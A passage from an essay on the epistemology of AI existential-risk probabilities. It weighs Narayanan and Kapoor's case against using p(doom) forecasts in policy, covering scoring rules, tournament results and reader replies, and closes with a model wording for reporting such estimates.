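Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the best record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

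These numbers are so large because hardly any of the imagined questions are about rare events. If someone asked the two forecasters 500 independent questions about one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of the events would happen. If the 1 per cent figures were right, that result would have less than a 1 per cent chance. So asking about enough small risks can reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates them. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer, because someone who is good at judging rare floods or bankruptcies may still be bad at judging AI.

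The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so their track records give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction to the AI experts' 3 per cent.

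Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. That is wrong for a forecaster with precise credences, who gets the best expected score by reporting them. In a footnote they accept that the rule rewards reporting the mean of a spread-out opinion, but say that the median might be closer to what we intuitively call the forecaster's belief. Bates raises the same disagreement about averages, and it doesn't show that reporting the mean exaggerates the risk.

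Their political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing their models openly, it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's strong hunch. Maya could have a coherent credence of 0.10 and still be unable to give that explanation.

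In their notes on further reading, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's account of confidence, which has three dimensions. They judge that AI forecasts do badly on two of them, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. The third is how much new information might change the estimate. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind, AI forecasts may be quite resilient, and they would get a high confidence rating if resilience were the only criterion. Pearl's patient who refuses to answer any questions raises the same problem.

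Some of the replies defend forecasting in general. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities is useful even for such unusual events. An EA Forum summary of the piece adds that probabilities make it possible to hold forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress, and work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, because they support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects. The show notes to *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuse them of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". That is unfair, since they object to governments using badly supported probabilities and say they have no objection in principle to probabilities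 for unique events.

A reader made a more damaging reply in the comments under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader thought such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

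Maya's safeguard fails their test. If the risk is negligible, it costs 5 units and achieves nothing. It would pass only if it had at least 5 units' worth of other benefits, as better computer security might. Governments should obviously adopt measures worthwhile at every level of risk. The difficult decisions are about measures that are wasteful if the risk is 0.1 per cent but essential if it is 10 per cent, and these always fail the test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this asymmetry because they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. They are entitled to that view about liberty, but the unreliability of the estimates doesn't establish it.

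Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) is hard to use because it is unclear what the forecaster assumes people will do about the risk. Maya's calculation needs the probability of a catastrophe without the safeguard. If her 10 per cent assumes that governments will adopt the safeguard, it is the risk that remains afterwards. Williams's 70 per cent at least has the right form, because it is conditional on no regulation or slowdown. Saeri and colleagues asked for two figures, one for business as usual and one for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous capabilities, the average was about 10 percentage points lower in the second case, at 12 per cent. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units, those efforts would be worth about 10 units. Saeri and colleagues admit, however, that the experts may have imagined different policies.

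Official bodies and researchers still use forecasts despite the dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on research by the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Saeri and colleagues go further, concluding that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action. They describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to their scale could move a risk across it. But a figure that depends so much on the wording of the question cannot support their conclusion without further argument, and this is the kind of use that Narayanan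 and Kapoor warned about.

Their criticism is strongest against probabilities given without explanation. They give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. People who react so differently to the numbers need to know the basis for them, and "low confidence" conveys very little about it.

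### A form of words

A report could avoid the phrase altogether. The figures here are Maya's, apart from an invented range for the members of her group:

> We considered whether AI will, within a five-year period before 2100, cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive. For a decision that requires a single probability, we would use 10 per cent if governments adopt no new safeguards. We chose this figure after considering the weaknesses of the evidence, mainly theoretical arguments and tests of existing systems. Further tests before 2030 will probably lower the figure to about 2 per cent, but they have about a 29 per cent chance of raising it to 30 per cent. Informed people could reasonably give figures from 2 to 30 per cent on the present evidence, and we are highly confident only that a reasonable figure lies between 0.1 and 60 per cent. Our members' estimates ranged from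 1 to 35 per cent.

An orthodox Bayesian can accept the 10 per cent as a credence, the sentence about tests as a statement of its resilience, and the wider ranges as claims about what other reasonable people might think. Someone who believes in imprecise probabilities can take "we would use" literally, as choosing a number for a calculation rather than reporting a belief. A supporter of Dempster–Shafer theory can do the same, though she would want the report to include how much of the evidence points each way. Hill, Bradley and Helgeson would recognise the three levels of a confidence ranking, and could advise a government with a lot at stake to use the wider ranges.
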